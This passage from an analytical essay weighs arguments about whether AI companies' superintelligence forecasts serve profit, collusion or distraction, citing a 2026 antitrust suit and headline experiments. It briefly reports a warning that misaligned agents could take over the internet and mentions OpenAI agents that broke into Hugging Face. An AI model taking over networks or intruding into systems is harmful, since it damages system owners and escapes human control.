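The premises are hard to deny. O'Sullivan notes that some estimates valued OpenAI at $500 billion before it had shown that it could cover its costs. He suggests that ordinary measures of business seem irrelevant to a company supposedly building humanity's last invention. Salvaggio points out that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, the same month the company planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He does not show that the estimate raised the price, but investors could not check the estimate because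 Anthropic had redacted much of the best evidence.

But some of the same executives have asked for limits on their own products. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the day he published his September essay, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter, and reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that all this work requires, had dissented two days earlier.

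Vonk compares Amodei to a baker who warns customers about his own bread. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

But some investors buy AI shares because the technology is powerful, and nobody buys bread for that reason. An investor who hears that a product might take over the internet could conclude that it must be very good. A company also loses less by asking all companies to slow down than by slowing down alone, so calls for restraint are good evidence of sincerity only when they commit the company to a real sacrifice. Accepting a binding speed limit would be a much larger sacrifice than letting in evaluators who may publish embarrassing findings.

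On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make these products in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave customers with less for their money. Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman had said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

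The argument about valuations treats predictions of superintelligence as a way to make money, while the suit treats an agreement to delay it as a way to short-change customers. Both could be true, because a company might attract investors with the prediction and then save on research by slowing down. But if critics can find a selfish motive for speeding up and another for slowing down, finding a motive is very weak evidence of what the executives believe.

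The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption. According to Huamani, they argue that the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But no company dares to slow down alone, as the laboratories' employees said in July. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". If the plaintiffs won and the government still refused to act, the companies could not lawfully agree to slow down together.

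### Distraction

The last of O'Sullivan's arguments is about what people neglect while they discuss superintelligence:

1. The public, lawmakers and donors have limited attention and money.
2. Warnings about superintelligence use up some of both.
3. The harms that AI already does therefore get less.
4. So the warnings protect the companies that do these harms.

O'Sullivan has many present harms in mind. Devices in Amazon's warehouses track workers' movements and even their bathroom breaks. Content moderators, most of them in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He thinks expecting the end of work makes it seem pointless to improve anyone's job. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) adds that science-fiction scenarios express fear without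 pointing to realistic policies. Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases, so he has a stake in drawing attention to present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the results.

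In the first and third studies, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on ratings of present harms.

| Study (2024) | Participants | AI's capability to cause present harms (scale of 1 to 5) | Impact of present harms (scale of 1 to 10) |
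|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not rated |
| 2, May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | not rated | −0.42 |
| 3, June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the effects should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if the headlines did nothing. After a correction for this, the fall in the second study narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Of the three increases, only the one in the first study remained significant after the correction.

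The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in the third study still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. But the study did not test the effect of years of such headlines, and it measured public opinion, while O'Sullivan is largely concerned with money and laws. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, overstates the result by treating it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

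Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction have not moved the public to sustained action. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the risk involves them. Concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, the public is not very interested in extinction, and talking about it is a poor way to distract them.

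O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence about laws. The order mentioned discrimination and labour but put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. He also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, whose work centres on extreme risks, and the European Union's AI Act, which covers both kinds of risk. The British case supports him best. But to show that attention to extreme risks distracted governments, he would have to show that they would otherwise have done more about present harms. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both the protections against discrimination and the reporting rules for large models, so at least in that case the two causes had the same opponent.

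His point about research money is stronger. Donors who feared a catastrophe paid for a field of AI safety research, and young researchers tend to go where there are jobs. Experiments with headlines can't measure what those researchers would have studied otherwise.

### Doubt can pay too

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, pointed out in 2018 that companies could also profit from scepticism about superintelligence. He had in mind the strategy tobacco companies adopted in the 1950s. They only had to persuade the public that scientists had not settled whether cigarettes were safe, and that regulation should therefore wait. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with acid rain and global warming.

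Baum thought AI was well suited to this strategy. Large companies might have profits to protect from regulation, they could borrow arguments from honest sceptics, and a technology without precedent would leave plenty of room for doubt. Academics also had a motive. Earlier promises about AI had ended in disappointment and funding cuts, and some researchers might play down superintelligence to protect the field from a repeat. He found only hints of such behaviour at the time. In a survey of 45 projects to build general AI, only two dismissed the risks.

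People now make the arguments he expected, though that does not mean they are insincere. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* opposes an international treaty on the ground that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". But many governments banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a person. The essay may still be right that superintelligence is far off, which would make a ban less urgent.

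Sceptics also face pressure from the other side. Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety debate needs AI skeptics* describes policy meetings at which people apologize before raising doubts about what AI can do. Scepticism may also harm the causes that sceptics care about. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the left has mocked or ignored AI, and so given up its part in a debate about billions of people's livelihoods. Assuming that AI will never be able to do workers' jobs does not help someone who wants workers to have more control over it.

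Baum's point suggests a test that anyone can run by comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells lawmakers. A company that wants investment has reason to say that superintelligence is near, but it also has reason to tell lawmakers that superintelligence is too remote to regulate.

### Large effects without an explosion

People can distrust the companies' forecasts and still expect AI to change a great deal. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, classify opinions by how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organizations need to change.

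Many heads of AI companies take the first seriously and neglect the second. Surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, seeing slower technical progress as the main protection. Others notice the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously, and have founded a research organization to do so.

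Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease. An opponent replies that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the opponent about the trials and ask how people could make testing faster without making it less safe.

They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Their first such test was the experiment in which agents did badly on questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers, and they plan to repeat it with newer models. But they think the pace of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to get better at withstanding attacks and accidents, rather than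 relying mainly on aligning the models or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

This programme's great advantage is that most of it would be worth carrying out with or without an explosion. It is also a better answer to the argument about inevitability than denying AI's abilities, because people still have decisions to make at every slow step that Kapoor and colleagues identify.

Its weakness is that harms may not have to pass through the same slow steps as benefits. A hospital has to approve a new treatment before any patient gains from it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them first. Stronger defences would help against such attacks, but judging whether they could keep up with AI that improved very quickly depends partly on the forecast that the programme tries to do without.

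### Truth and authority

Of the four arguments, only the one about profit weakens the case for S1, and only by giving readers a reason to put less weight on executives' unsupported claims and on figures that outsiders cannot check.

The arguments about inevitability, power and distraction concern what happens when people believe S1, so they do not count against its truth. They are relevant to who should decide, which people can agree on while disagreeing about the forecast. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence, but still objects to pursuing it. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust suit, says that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements. His clients' case requires only that rivals should not settle safety among themselves, and does not depend on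 AI being harmless.

The case for giving the public a say in AI is strong even if the companies are wrong about superintelligence, because everyone still lives with the power and money that the belief has brought those companies. If they are right, everyone shares the danger. O'Sullivan suggests giving workers a say in decisions about the software that manages them, putting some computing resources under public or cooperative ownership, and requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. He would also give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI and have governments agree on limits to the most dangerous research. He says none of these proposals depends on whether superintelligence arrives.

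That is right about who should decide, but the forecast affects how long they have. Ireland's citizens' assembly began its work on abortion in November 2016, and the country voted in May 2018. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, those eighteen months would bring about fifteen years of progress at today's pace. Citizens who wanted a say would therefore have to start before they knew whether the forecast was true.
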